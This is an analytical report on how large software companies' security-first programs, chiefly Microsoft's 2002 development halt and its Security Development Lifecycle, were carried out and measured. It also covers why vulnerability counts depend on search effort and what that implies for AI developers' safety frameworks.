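# What security-first programs at large software companies achieved, and what they suggest for AI developers

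## What a corporate security program is and how to measure its effect

Software companies run security programs to give attackers fewer ways into their products and to limit the damage when one gets in. The fullest form is a secure-development program, a company-wide set of required security steps for designing, writing, testing and releasing software. Typical steps are training for programmers, a written list of likely attacks on each new design, automated checks of the code, and a pre-release review by people outside the product team. Some large companies have gone further and declared that security would come before new features, as Microsoft did in 2002 and 2023.

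A company that puts security ahead of features accepts delays when the two conflict. Its engineers may spend a week repairing old code instead of building something a customer asked for, and a product that fails its security review ships late even if a rival's ships on time. A company that trains everybody in security but still ships such a product on the original date also has a security program, and an outsider may not be able to tell the two companies apart for a year or two.

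Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, now make similar promises. In published safety frameworks, they state which model capabilities require which safeguards before training or release continues. Following these frameworks can mean accepting delays despite pressure from competitors, something software companies have been trying to do for more than twenty years.

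### Vulnerabilities, patches and the CVE catalog

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not allow, such as reading private files or taking control of the machine. Many vulnerabilities are memory-safety flaws, in which a program misuses memory, for example by writing past the end of the space it reserved for some data or by using space it has already given back. Programs in C and C++ are prone to these flaws, which newer languages such as Rust largely prevent.

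Software makers usually fix a security flaw with a patch, a change to the code that reaches users as an update. NIST (2022), the US standards agency, also mentions more drastic remedies, such as removing the affected function. A patch protects only the people who install it, and many install it late.

Each entry in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities has a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier, and people in the field call the entry itself "a CVE". The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines the identifier as a reference to one specific vulnerability, so that several parties can be sure they are discussing the same one. People also use CVEs to measure how secure a product is, but they are much less suited to that purpose.

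Software makers and vulnerability databases grade flaws by severity. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, describes the two parts of the common scoring system, CVSS, which are how easily an attacker can use a flaw and how much harm follows to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, uses a simpler scale, described in its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). A flaw rates as high if ordinary browsing can trigger it, moderate if it requires unusual and complex steps from the victim, and low if it is an annoyance such as a safe crash. "Critical" is technically the same as high, but Mozilla reserves it for flaws that are already public or that attackers are already using. Mozilla generally grades a flaw by the symptoms of the crash, without first building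 a working attack, and assumes that somebody with enough patience could build one.

An exploited vulnerability is one that attackers are known to have used. A single flaw is often not enough for an attack. Firefox, for example, runs each website's code in a sandbox, a separate process with few privileges, so an attacker usually needs to combine several flaws to take over the browser. Most flaws are never exploited. Poireault (2026) reports that 1% of a recent group of AI-discovered vulnerabilities were exploited in the wild.

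### Three kinds of evidence

Activity measures record what a program did, such as how many staff it trained, how much code it reviewed, and how many accounts it covered with stronger login checks. They are easy to collect and show whether the announced work took place. A company that declares a priority and cannot produce any such figures probably did not do much. But activity measures cannot show that a product became harder to attack, because the company controls the numbers almost entirely and a programmer can sit through a course and go on making the same mistakes.

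Counts of vulnerabilities found come closer to measuring the goal. Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, call them the most common way to measure software security. They are useful for learning what kinds of mistakes a product contains and where in the code those mistakes cluster. But they are an unreliable estimate of how many flaws remain, because a count rises both when there are more flaws and when more people look for them.

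Another way to measure a program's effect is by the harm from attacks, such as break-ins, stolen data and exploited vulnerabilities. These are outcome measures, which track what changed as a result of the program, and they are what customers care about. The data are incomplete because some victims never notice the attack and others don't disclose it. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attacks for Google, cautions that its count of zero-days in 2025 (vulnerabilities that attackers used before a patch was public) may not include all of them. Harm also depends on things the software's maker does not control, such as which targets interest attackers that year and how fast customers install patches.

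Far more vulnerabilities are disclosed than are exploited to do harm. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities across the industry in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026) in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. Over those eight months, 141 vulnerabilities were exploited, against 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds, which is serious, but there was still fewer than one exploited vulnerability for every two hundred disclosures. The researchers attribute the increase to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working attacks, rather than to a surge in new zero-days. Where a patch already exists, the harm depends on how quickly customers install it. Any single company has so few exploited vulnerabilities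 a year that the number can change considerably by chance.

### The search-effort problem

Suppose a product contains N flaws. One unit of search, which could be an hour of a tester's time or a fixed amount of computing, has a probability p of finding any given flaw. After E units of search, a given flaw has escaped every one of them with probability (1 − p)^E. The expected number of finds is therefore

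flaws found = N × (1 − (1 − p)^E)

Here is the formula with p = 0.0001:

| Flaws present (N) | Search effort (E) | Flaws found (about) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 58 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 993 |
| 500 | 1,200 | 57 |

The rows with 1,000 flaws describe the same software. If testers lose interest and effort drops from 600 to 250, the count falls by more than half, and a company could present that as the success of its program. If searching becomes easier and effort instead rises to 50,000, the count goes up seventeenfold and the same company looks negligent. In the row with 500 flaws, the program has removed half of the flaws, but the published figure falls only from 58 to 57 because outsiders are searching twice as hard.

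When p × E is small, the formula gives roughly N × p × E, so we can't estimate the number of flaws from the count without knowing the search effort. When E is very large, the count approaches N, the total number of flaws. A low count is therefore good evidence of few flaws only when the search was extensive.

In practice, testers find the easy flaws first, so p is not the same for every flaw, and a new tool may find flaws that no amount of work with the old one would have found. The underlying difficulty, which Ozment and Schechter described in *Milk or Wine* (2006), is that the rate of discovery depends on the effort and skill of the people looking, and vulnerability reports don't record either.

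Mozilla put much more effort into searching Firefox for security bugs in 2026. It had fixed 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025, then fixed 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. The increase came from a new search system rather than from more careless programming. The system set AI models, chiefly Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to search the code file by file and back up each suspected flaw with a test that triggers it. One of the bugs was 15 years old and another 20, and others had survived years of fuzzing, which is automated testing with random or malformed input. Of the 271 bugs that Mozilla credited to Mythos in the release Firefox 150, 180 were rated high severity. On the table's assumptions, going from 25 finds to 423 would take about 22 times the effort, though part of Firefox's increase surely came from a better p.

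Security fixes in Google's Chrome browser also increased. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google: We fixed More Chrome Bugs in June Than Over Past 2 Years* (2026) reports 1,072 security fixes in two June releases, with help from internal AI tools, compared with 1,036 in the previous 23 releases. Microsoft's counts also rose in 2026. All of these counts, including the before-and-after counts that Microsoft published for its first program, may depend partly on how much effort went into finding bugs.

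### Other things that move the count

Larger products have more room for flaws, so researchers usually divide vulnerability counts by lines of code, but this helps less than one might hope. Ozment and Schechter found no significant correlation between how much code a release of the OpenBSD operating system added or changed and how many vulnerabilities it introduced, although they had few releases to test.

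A version's age matters when comparing vulnerabilities because flaws take a long time to surface. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) studied the "honeymoon" between a release and its first disclosed vulnerability. In Shi and colleagues' data, half of OpenBSD's vulnerabilities were patched more than 477 days after the release that introduced them, and half of Firefox's more than 308 days after. Comparing a new version's first year with an old version's whole life will therefore make the new version look better, whatever the company did between the two releases.

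The more people and machines use a product (its installed base), the more testers and attackers search it for flaws.

Public vulnerability counts also miss fixes that nobody announces. Before OpenBSD's version 2.2, its developers audited the whole system and fixed many vulnerabilities without reporting them, which is one reason Ozment and Schechter started their data at version 2.3. Even among the OpenBSD vulnerabilities that the project did publish, Shi and colleagues found that 136 of 263 had no CVE. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that CVE counts alone are an unreliable measure, since vendors need not assign CVEs to what they find internally. This makes security programs harder to judge, because a good program shifts discovery from outsiders to the company's own staff, and that alone can lower the public count even if the total number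 of flaws stays the same.

The rules for counting vulnerabilities change too. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* points out that the advisory for Firefox 150 listed 41 CVE entries. Three of those entries bundled 154, 55 and 107 bugs, according to Mozilla, or 316 in all. By the third quarter of 2026, Mozilla had begun to publish a separate advisory for each internally found memory-safety flaw. Under that rule, the same release would have shown around 350 entries. Counts of Microsoft's older security bulletins have the same problem, since one bulletin could cover several vulnerabilities.

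By contrast, a company can invest heavily in exploit defenses without lowering its count of flaws, because these features leave a flaw in place but make it harder to use. OpenBSD added guards around a sensitive area of memory and began to place data at random addresses. Ozment and Schechter had no unbiased way to credit either change, so they expected their figures to understate the system's improvement. More recently, researchers found several ways out of Firefox's sandbox by tampering with a certain kind of shared object, and Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default. When its staff later read the logs of the AI search, they saw many attempts at the same escape, all of which failed.

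### What studies across many projects have found

The academic argument began with a pessimistic result. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla asked whether continually finding and patching flaws leaves fewer to find. He could not rule out that the rate of discovery stays constant over long periods. Only one of the four operating systems he examined showed a decline, and that result had confounding factors.

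Ozment and Schechter replied with a study of OpenBSD, which they chose because its developers had long put security first and because every change to its code is public. They followed fifteen versions over seven and a half years, from 1998 to 2005, and traced each of 140 reported vulnerabilities back to the version that introduced it. Of these, 87 (62%) were already in the code at the start of that period. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, with 95% confidence intervals of about 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. The decline was slow, and the median old flaw survived at least 2.6 years. Using a statistical model, they estimated that 67.6% of the old flaws had been found, which implies that about 40 were still in the code.

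How much this proves depends on how hard people searched for flaws in each half of the period, which the researchers could not observe. If people searched equally hard in both halves, the fall from 58 to 28 means that the first half's work removed about half of the old flaws, and OpenBSD was running out of them. If people searched half as hard in the second half, the same fall could have occurred even if there were so many flaws that the fixes barely reduced the total. The first explanation seems more likely because OpenBSD advertised its security and kept attracting attention, but the data do not confirm that judgment.

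Shi and colleagues extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of Firefox, with 1,630 vulnerabilities. In both products the number of known vulnerabilities per line of code fell over time. In newly written code it fluctuated with no clear improvement, even though people have had less time to find flaws in new code, which should make it look better than it is. Most of the gain in these two projects seems to have come from repairing existing code. This raises doubts about secure-development programs, which are supposed to make programmers write safer code from the start.

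Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, tested whether fixes become rarer and harder to come by, as economic models of security predict. They used 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for the web server Apache and 21 for the related Tomcat. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. The additional people may have produced more fixes, or they may have joined because there were more flaws to fix, so it is hard to treat the number of fixes as a measure of the software alone.

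None of this compares projects that follow good security practice with projects that do not. Zahan and colleagues attempted that comparison in 2022, using 2,422 packages from npm and PyPI, the main public libraries of reusable JavaScript and Python code. They scored the packages with OpenSSF Scorecard, an automated tool that rates a project from 0 to 10 on practices such as code review. They expected packages with higher scores to have fewer reported vulnerabilities, but each extra point on the overall score was associated with about half a vulnerability more.

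The study does not show that code review causes flaws. The score explained only 4% of the variation. The packages were very popular, averaging 72 million downloads, and the study did not control for popularity, which probably brings both better practices and more people looking for flaws. The sample also included only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, so it excluded any project whose good practices had kept it free of reported vulnerabilities.

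*Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) addressed many of these problems. It covered 146,951 npm projects, adjusted for age, size, downloads, contributors and number of dependencies (the outside packages a project relies on), and matched high-scoring projects with similar low-scoring ones. Higher scores were associated with fewer vulnerabilities, the reverse of the earlier study's finding. The difference suggests that results depend heavily on study design.

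The newer result also has weaknesses. It counts open vulnerabilities, which are those reported but not yet fixed, and includes the ones in dependencies. The count therefore partly measures how promptly a project updates rather than how many flaws its programmers create. The overall score also includes a check for unfixed vulnerabilities, so some of the link between the score and the count may be built in. When Zahan and Williams looked at practices one at a time, active maintenance and restrictions on who can change the main code were still associated with fewer open vulnerabilities. Code review was associated with more. They suggest that reviewers notice more problems, in which case the count would again reflect search effort. The data come from a single snapshot, so the study cannot show whether the practices came before the better results.

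### What a fair comparison would need

A convincing test of a company's security program would compare versions of a product from before and after the program began. It would compare them at the same age and by the same counting rule, counting each bug separately and including those the company found and fixed privately. It would date each flaw to the release that introduced it, since a program that starts this year did not cause flaws in code from fifteen years ago. It would also need a similar product without such a program for comparison, because companies tend to start these programs after an unusually bad year, and the next year might have been better anyway. Finally, it would count exploited vulnerabilities, since otherwise it would miss the effect of defenses that make bugs harder to exploit.

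It is hard to measure how much effort people have put into finding a product's flaws. In *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity* (2006), Steven Christey of MITRE argued that a long history of bugs is a poor guide to a product's current security. He proposed asking how extensively people had audited the software, who they were, and how complex the remaining flaws are. Ozment and Schechter considered using the market price of a new flaw instead. If researchers could sell flaws on an open market, the price would approximate the labor it takes to find one, and a rising price would mean the software was becoming more secure. But the firms that were buying flaws did not disclose their prices.

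In principle, automated search makes a more direct test possible. A company could run the same AI model, with the same instructions and computing budget, on the old and new versions and compare the flaws it finds. That would hold E fixed, but it would still miss the kinds of flaw the model is bad at finding.

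## Microsoft's 2002 halt to Windows development and the process that followed

In early 2002 Microsoft stopped adding features to Windows for about two months so that its engineers could look for vulnerabilities. The halt grew into the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a program that Microsoft made mandatory in 2004. After the large one-time expense of the halt, the SDL added work to every later product.

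### The worms of 2001

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. In July 2001 the Code Red worm began to spread through Internet Information Services (IIS), Microsoft's web server. It infected more than 300,000 Windows computers in two weeks, according to an ABC News figure that Microsoft later repeated. Nimda followed in September. eWeek reported that it combined several well-known attacks on IIS and the Internet Explorer browser, and could spread through e-mail, file sharing and website downloads.

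John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, advised companies hit by both worms to look at rival web servers immediately, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner* (2001). He complained that patches for IIS, Microsoft's web server, arrived "almost weekly". In eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS*, he compared IIS to a Fiat, a car to buy only if you are prepared to have it repaired a lot. The Windows division spent the next weeks reviewing its security programs and holding conference calls with key customers, according to *Get Secure, Stay Secure* (Cherry, 2001).

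Microsoft's security staff had struggled for some time to persuade product groups to fix flaws. Christopher Budd, who joined the Microsoft Security Response Center in April 2001, recalled in BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012) that security response had such low priority that the center, which handles vulnerability reports, belonged to the Windows Server marketing organization. Product groups resisted fixes so often that the center's staff kept a list of the usual excuses, including the claim that nobody would find a flaw because nobody had found it so far.

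Microsoft already had a central team for preventing vulnerabilities, the Secure Windows Initiative. *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* (Howard, 2000) describes it as a consulting group that helped many product teams with training, tools and testing. In a collection of memories that Microsoft published twenty years after the memo, Michael Howard, one of the group's members, wrote that working with individual teams went well but did not scale.

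A better method came from the group building .NET, Microsoft's new platform for programs and web services. In October 2001 its security team asked Howard to look at some bugs it had found. The findings led the group to pause development, train everybody and search for more bugs. Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance, told Stevenson in a September 2002 interview for CODE Magazine that this pause involved between one and two thousand people. Lipner's colleagues then drew up a similar plan for Windows, which senior managers approved in December, before Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, wrote to the staff.

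### What Gates ordered

Gates sent his memo to all employees on 15 January 2002. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed it in full. He wrote that when adding features conflicts with fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". The rule was to apply to every kind of software at every stage of development, and products were to be secure without the customer having to adjust them. He called the initiative Trustworthy Computing, as was the group that ran it until 2014, and it covered privacy and availability as well as security. He argued for this on commercial grounds. Microsoft wanted customers to entrust more of their data and business to networked services built on .NET, and he expected them to refuse if they did not trust the software.

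The memo contains no budget or numerical target. It also leaves open who decides when a product manager and a security engineer disagree about a release.

Reactions outside the company were mixed. The Register suspected a publicity exercise, since Microsoft had taken years to achieve the success Gates cited, a change to the Outlook e-mail program to stop viruses. *Results, Not Resolutions* (Schneier on Security, 2002) took the view that trust has to be earned and offered a guide for judging the company's progress. In *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, Cherry (2002) pointed out that this was Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but he gave it a better chance than the others because it came from the top executive and covered all product groups.

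Budd thought the memo was sincere, though it also served as publicity. He said it ended the resistance from product groups and gave people defending security equal weight with those mainly concerned with revenue and growth. Gates had ordered more than equal weight, but Budd's description is probably closer to how the rule worked in daily arguments.

### Two months without new features

In the last week of January, about four people trained all 8,500 people who contributed to Windows, filling a 950-person room ten times. Program managers, developers and testers took separate courses. From 1 February, they all worked only on security. Cherry (2002) reported in *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* that program managers reviewed the specifications of their features, developers reviewed their code, and testers reviewed their test plans.

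Lipner told Stevenson that the teams began with threat models, which are structured lists of how someone might attack each component, and used them to decide which code to examine first. A database recorded a developer's sign-off on every file in Windows. The teams gave sample code the highest priority, even though it never runs as part of Windows, because outside programmers copy it into their own products along with any flaws. By the end of March the teams had changed parts of the design and knew what else they had to fix. Much of the fixing and testing took place during ordinary development over the following months.

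Accounts differ on how many engineers the halt involved and how long it lasted. In a July 2002 e-mail to customers, archived by the Linux users' group KCLUG (2002), Gates wrote that Microsoft had put the work of more than 8,500 engineers on hold, and that the halt took nearly twice the 30 days he had expected. Howard and Lipner (2003), in *Inside the Windows security push*, also give two months. But in April 2003 Microsoft (2003) gave figures of more than 11,000 Windows engineers and ten weeks, and Thurrott (2002), in *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*, put the halt at 10 to 12 weeks. The larger headcount probably includes people from other divisions who took the training, and the longer durations may include some of the repair work.

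Other products, including the database SQL Server, the mail server Exchange, and Office, had their own halts of one to two months between March and the summer. Lipner said the press had missed these halts, and he doubted they would have happened without the company-wide initiative.

### What the halt cost

Gates put the cost at more than $100 million. Fisher (2002), in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*, attributed most of that to the pause in writing code. The figure looks low. If 8,500 people worked on security for two months, they spent about 1,400 engineer-years, and $100 million is roughly $70,000 per engineer-year.

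Microsoft's *Form 10-K for the Fiscal Year Ended June 30, 2002* (2002) reports that the company spent $4.31 billion on research and development that year and had 20,800 people in that work at the end of it, which comes to about $207,000 per person. At that rate the halt would have cost around $290 million. Microsoft later restated its research spending for the year to count stock options, which raises the total to $6.30 billion and the cost of the halt to about $430 million. Both estimates include buildings, equipment and outside contracts, which the company would have paid for anyway, so they are more of an upper range than a correction to Gates's figure, which probably covers mostly the engineers' pay.

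Even the higher estimates were small for Microsoft. The table uses results for the same fiscal year from Microsoft's annual report (2002).

| Fiscal 2002 | Amount | $100 million as a share | $290 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $28.4 billion | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Research and development | $4.3 billion | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Operating income | $11.9 billion | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Net income | $7.8 billion | 1.3% | 3.7% |

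At the lower figure, the halt cost Microsoft less than five days of profit. Microsoft continued spending afterward. At the launch of Windows Server 2003, chief executive Steve Ballmer spoke of a $200 million investment in Trustworthy Computing, according to MCP Magazine's *Viewpoint* (2003).

None of these figures includes the cost of shipping late. Windows Server 2003 had been due in late 2001, alongside Windows XP. It slipped into 2002 when development fell behind, before anyone had planned a halt. On 28 February 2002 Microsoft moved it again, to the second half of the year. Microsoft gave Trustworthy Computing as one of the reasons, in a statement that appears in *Security Initiative Delays .Net Server--Again* (Galli, 2002). Cherry (2002) cautioned in *Windows .NET Server Delayed* that other development problems might also be to blame. Microsoft later moved the date to early 2003, and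 the server went on sale on 24 April 2003. It was about sixteen months late, and security can account for at most the last ten or so.

Scott Bekker had proposed in MCP Magazine's *News Analysis* (2002) that outsiders could judge whether the review was serious by checking that Microsoft removed some features from the server and did not ship it much before the end of 2002. He argued that a quick month-long review would achieve nothing for customers. He pointed to the programming tool Visual Studio .NET, which had gone through a security review and shipped on schedule, but an outside security company then reported that one of its security fixes had introduced new problems. Windows Server 2003 met both of his conditions, though servers hardly needed the feature that Microsoft cut, which let computers discover nearby devices.

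The effect on the next desktop version of Windows, known as Longhorn and later as Windows Vista, is harder to judge. Microsoft first planned it for 2003. In April 2002 it moved the date to 2004, but by then Longhorn had also grown from a minor update into a major release with a new file system and new graphics, as BetaNews' *Longhorn Pushed to 2004, .NET Server to Debut 2003* (2002) reported. Microsoft later took engineers off Longhorn to finish Service Pack 2, a large security update for Windows XP. A spokesperson said in InternetNews' *Microsoft Keeps Longhorn Release Schedule Obscure* (2004) that this pushed Longhorn's first test version from late 2004 to early 2005.

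Vista did not go on sale to consumers until 30 January 2007, according to Wikipedia's *Windows Vista*. Redmond Channel Partner's *Security Woes Hamper Microsoft Release* (2006) traced the delay back to Gates's order of 2002. But a two-month halt and a slip of a few months in testing do not account for a delay of more than three years. *Programming Windows*, a history of the product, says few people at the time believed that a company of Microsoft's size was unable to work on the service pack and Longhorn at the same time. Security probably caused a modest part of Vista's delay and gave Microsoft an acceptable explanation for more of the delay than it caused.

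### Why Microsoft could afford it

Microsoft could stop work on its main product partly because it had $38.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, and partly because customers were unlikely to go elsewhere in the meantime. Microsoft reported in its annual filing that it had license agreements with virtually all the major PC makers. Budd estimates that his center and the Secure Windows Initiative were responsible for protecting about 90% of the people on the internet. A press report from the Longhorn years, reposted as Apolyton's *Battling Google, Microsoft changes how it builds software*, described the company's position in operating systems and basic office software as a near-monopoly in little danger in the short term.

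The timing also helped, because Windows XP had gone on sale in October 2001 and no new desktop version was close to release. The new server version was an incremental update that many customers were in no hurry to buy. When Microsoft announced its delay to April 2003, resellers told CRN (*Windows.Net Server 2003 Pushed Back To April*) that their customers were still busy moving to Windows 2000, and an analyst at the research firm IDC thought many customers would be relieved.

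Microsoft did face competition in servers. The same filing lists IBM, Sun and the free operating system Linux among its rivals, and another analyst warned in CRN that repeated delays made Linux look better. But Gartner was telling customers to consider leaving IIS because of its security record. Microsoft could lose sales through either delays or poor security, so competition gave it some reason to improve security. The halt is therefore weak evidence of what Microsoft would have done if a rival had been winning customers with features.

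### The Security Development Lifecycle, phase by phase

Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, explain that the halts squeezed tasks that belong at different stages of a product's development into a few weeks. In February 2002, engineers were writing threat models for a server that customers were already testing, a stage at which design changes are expensive. The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) spreads these tasks over the whole life of a product.

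In the requirements phase, a product team first asks the central security team for an advisor, whom Microsoft staff called the "security buddy". The advisor reviews the plans, recommends which security milestones the product should meet given its size and risk, and warns managers if the security work falls behind. There is no code to inspect yet, so the advisor's job is to catch missing requirements and unrealistic schedules while they are still easy to correct.

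During design, the team lists the product's attack surface, meaning the parts an attacker can reach. A feature should be on by default only if the vast majority of users need it, and it should run with as few privileges as possible. This step catches unnecessary exposure and limits the damage from undiscovered flaws. In Windows Server 2003, Microsoft switched off or restricted more than 20 services, including IIS. It wanted to remove some old features, but customers still depended on them, so it left them in and turned them off.

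Threat modeling also belongs to this phase. For each component, the team writes down what needs protecting, how someone could get at it, what could go wrong and how likely that is, and then chooses countermeasures. For a program that opens documents sent by e-mail, the team would note that a stranger controls the contents of those documents and that a malformed one might take over the program. The team might then run the document-reading code with few privileges and mark it for extra review and testing. Threat modeling can catch design mistakes, such as a service that carries out any request without checking who sent it. A programmer reading the code line by line could easily miss such a mistake, because each line does what its author intended.

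During implementation, coding standards steer programmers away from risky constructions, such as older C functions for copying text that can write past the end of a buffer. Static analysis tools then examine the code without running it and catch common errors, including buffer overruns, arithmetic that exceeds the largest number a variable can hold, and variables that a program reads before setting. Microsoft ran one such tool, PREfix, across all of Windows every couple of weeks and had people check what it flagged.

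Fuzzing often catches errors that static analysis misses, because engineers build or configure a fuzzer for each file format and network protocol. A short run that finds no errors is weak evidence that the code is safe. Code review by trained developers covers errors that the tools do not look for and shows toolmakers which checks to add.

**Verification.** When the product is complete enough for outside testing, the team holds a security push, a short period of further code review and testing like the one in 2002. The server happened to have reached that stage when Microsoft decided on the halt, but Lipner and Howard came to think the timing was right because reviewers see the finished code and can also examine old code left unchanged in the new version. Ozment and Schechter's OpenBSD study showed that old code deserves this attention.

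In the release phase, two to six months before completion, the central team carries out the Final Security Review. The product team fills in a questionnaire and sits for an interview. The reviewers recheck bugs that the product team first recorded as security problems and later dismissed. They also test whether newly reported flaws in similar software affect this product. Major releases also get penetration testing, in which specialists attack the product as an outsider would. The review is meant to show whether the earlier phases worked, not to find every remaining flaw, which Lipner and Howard call infeasible.

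In the response phase, after release, the team assesses vulnerability reports, issues updates and holds a post-mortem on what went wrong. An isolated mistake may need only a patch, but other cases lead to a new rule in the scanning tools or a review of a whole subsystem, so that the company catches the same kind of mistake elsewhere before an outsider does.

### Which steps mattered most

The central team agreed that threat modeling was the most important part of the SDL. Microsoft's April 2003 account offers some support, since half of the bugs from the Windows push were found through threat-model analysis. Lipner and Howard argue that bug counts understate its value, because a good threat model prevents flaws that would otherwise need to be found later.

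They said penetration testing "is not the way to achieve security" and considered threat modeling, code review, automated tools and fuzzing much more thorough. If testers find many flaws during the Final Security Review, the team should go back to the phases that failed rather than fix only the flaws on the testers' list. A few testers working for a few weeks can find only a sample of a product's flaws, so a long list suggests that many more remain.

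Lipner and Howard acknowledge that this ranking rests on the team's observations and opinions. By 2005 Microsoft had not removed any step from the SDL, so it had not seen what happened without one. The people who made the ranking had also designed the process. Their low opinion of penetration testing is somewhat more credible, because the testing was part of their own review and they had little reason to underrate it.

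### Who could hold back a release

The SDL applied to any software that Microsoft expected to handle personal or sensitive information, to be used in an organization, or to connect to a network. Very few products were exempt. Lipner and Howard give the example of a game for young children, and even that was not allowed to weaken the security of the system it ran on. Engineers on covered products had to take security training every year, because types of attack that were minor at their last training could become important. Microsoft also gave product teams measures of their own progress and planned to report the totals regularly to senior executives.

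The Secure Windows Initiative became the central security team. It maintained the rules, taught the courses, supplied the advisors, investigated reported vulnerabilities and ran the Final Security Reviews. Microsoft kept it small relative to the engineering staff so that product teams would remain responsible for their own code. In *Lessons Learned About Building Secure Software*, Lipner later attributed much of the SDL's success to the team's focus on helping developers build secure software.

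The team could also enforce some requirements. Product groups could not ship covered software without a Final Security Review, and they did not choose their own reviewers. Microsoft later described the central team as enforcing design reviews, threat models and coding rules during development. The first such review, in late 2002 and early 2003, significantly changed the default settings of Windows Server 2003 before it shipped.

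The review gave the product group and top management a picture of how well the software was likely to withstand attack, and Lipner and Howard write that it was "not simply a pass/fail exercise". An unfavorable review would therefore have delayed a product only if senior executives were willing to back the reviewers against the product group. In 2002 they were, and Lipner and Howard say the security pushes would have been much harder without that support.

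## Whether Microsoft's process reduced vulnerabilities

In Microsoft's published counts, products that went through the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) had far fewer reported flaws, often half as many or fewer. The staff who ran the SDL produced most of those counts, and the figures depend on how hard outsiders were searching for flaws. Better evidence comes from researchers who ran the same test on three versions of Microsoft Office, although their result doesn't show that the SDL was the cause.

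### Windows Server 2003 and its predecessor

Microsoft issued 40 critical or important security bulletins for Windows 2000 in its first 320 days on sale. It issued nine over the same period for Windows Server 2003, whose development it had paused, according to figures Michael Howard posted on a Microsoft blog in early 2004. The paper by Lipner and Howard extended the comparison to a full year. *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005) gave the totals as 62 for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a fall of 61%. Later that year, Howard put the fall at 63% in an interview that Microsoft (2005) published.

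The two percentages probably describe the same comparison with slightly different counting. Howard's 63% refers to vulnerabilities rather than bulletins, and a count of 23 instead of 24 would produce it. The totals of 62 and 24 may also be counts of vulnerabilities, although Lipner and Howard label them bulletins in their chart. If they were bulletins, the count for Windows Server 2003 would have risen from nine to 24 in the last 45 days of its first year, but Microsoft issued only 45 bulletins for all its products in 2004.

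The comparison is fairer because it covers both products at the same age. But Microsoft had no "important" rating in 2000, so its staff re-rated the old bulletins before counting them, and critics objected. Howard replied in Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) that the staff had applied the same rules to both products.

Microsoft's bulletin totals for all products were also falling. Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* gives 100 in 2000, 60 in 2001 and 72 in 2002, and Naraine gives 51 for 2003. If bulletins for Windows servers had fallen in the same proportion from 2000 to 2003, the 40 would have become about 20. The actual figure was nine, so the newer server probably had fewer flaws, but comparing 40 with nine overstates the difference.

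Even the company-wide totals are hard to interpret. In late 2003 Microsoft began releasing patches monthly, which made it easier to cover several flaws in one bulletin. Russ Cooper, who edited a mailing list on Windows security, told Redmond Channel Partner that he disliked using bulletin totals as an indicator because service packs also contained undocumented fixes.

Lipner and Howard wrote that it was too early to make conclusive claims for the SDL, because the samples were small and the time periods short. They were less cautious in their conclusion, where they described the process as effective at reducing vulnerabilities.

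### Databases, mail and the web server

Microsoft compared SQL Server 2000 and Exchange 2000 before and after each received a service pack, a large bundle of fixes for a product already on sale. The service packs contained the results of the products' security halts in 2002. Howard counted 13 security bulletins for SQL Server in the 15 months before its service pack and three in the 15 months after. For Exchange, the count fell from seven in the 21 months before to one after. The customers stayed largely the same, so this comparison avoids the problem of a new version that few people have installed yet. But the numbers are small, and an older product may have fewer easily found flaws left regardless of what its maker does.

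*Which database is more secure?* (Litchfield, 2006) gives a longer record. It lists the flaws that outside researchers had reported and Microsoft and Oracle had fixed since late 2000. The SQL Server list has 42 flaws in 2002, three in 2003 and none from then until November 2006. The year before the service pack was therefore exceptionally bad, and almost any later period would have looked better. Still, three years without a listed flaw are hard to explain by luck. David Litchfield, whose company NGSSoftware searched for flaws in databases, knew of good researchers who were still looking, and he credited the SDL.

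Oracle is a useful comparison because it sold a similar product, which Litchfield was also searching for flaws. He lists 154 fixed Oracle flaws for 2005 and 2006 alone. He had a stake in the comparison, since his firm, NGSSoftware, had taken part in Microsoft's SDL. Another researcher, Matthew Conover, asked whether NGSSoftware had found flaws in private audits that Microsoft then fixed without a bulletin. In *Which is more secure?*, Litchfield (2006) said it had not.

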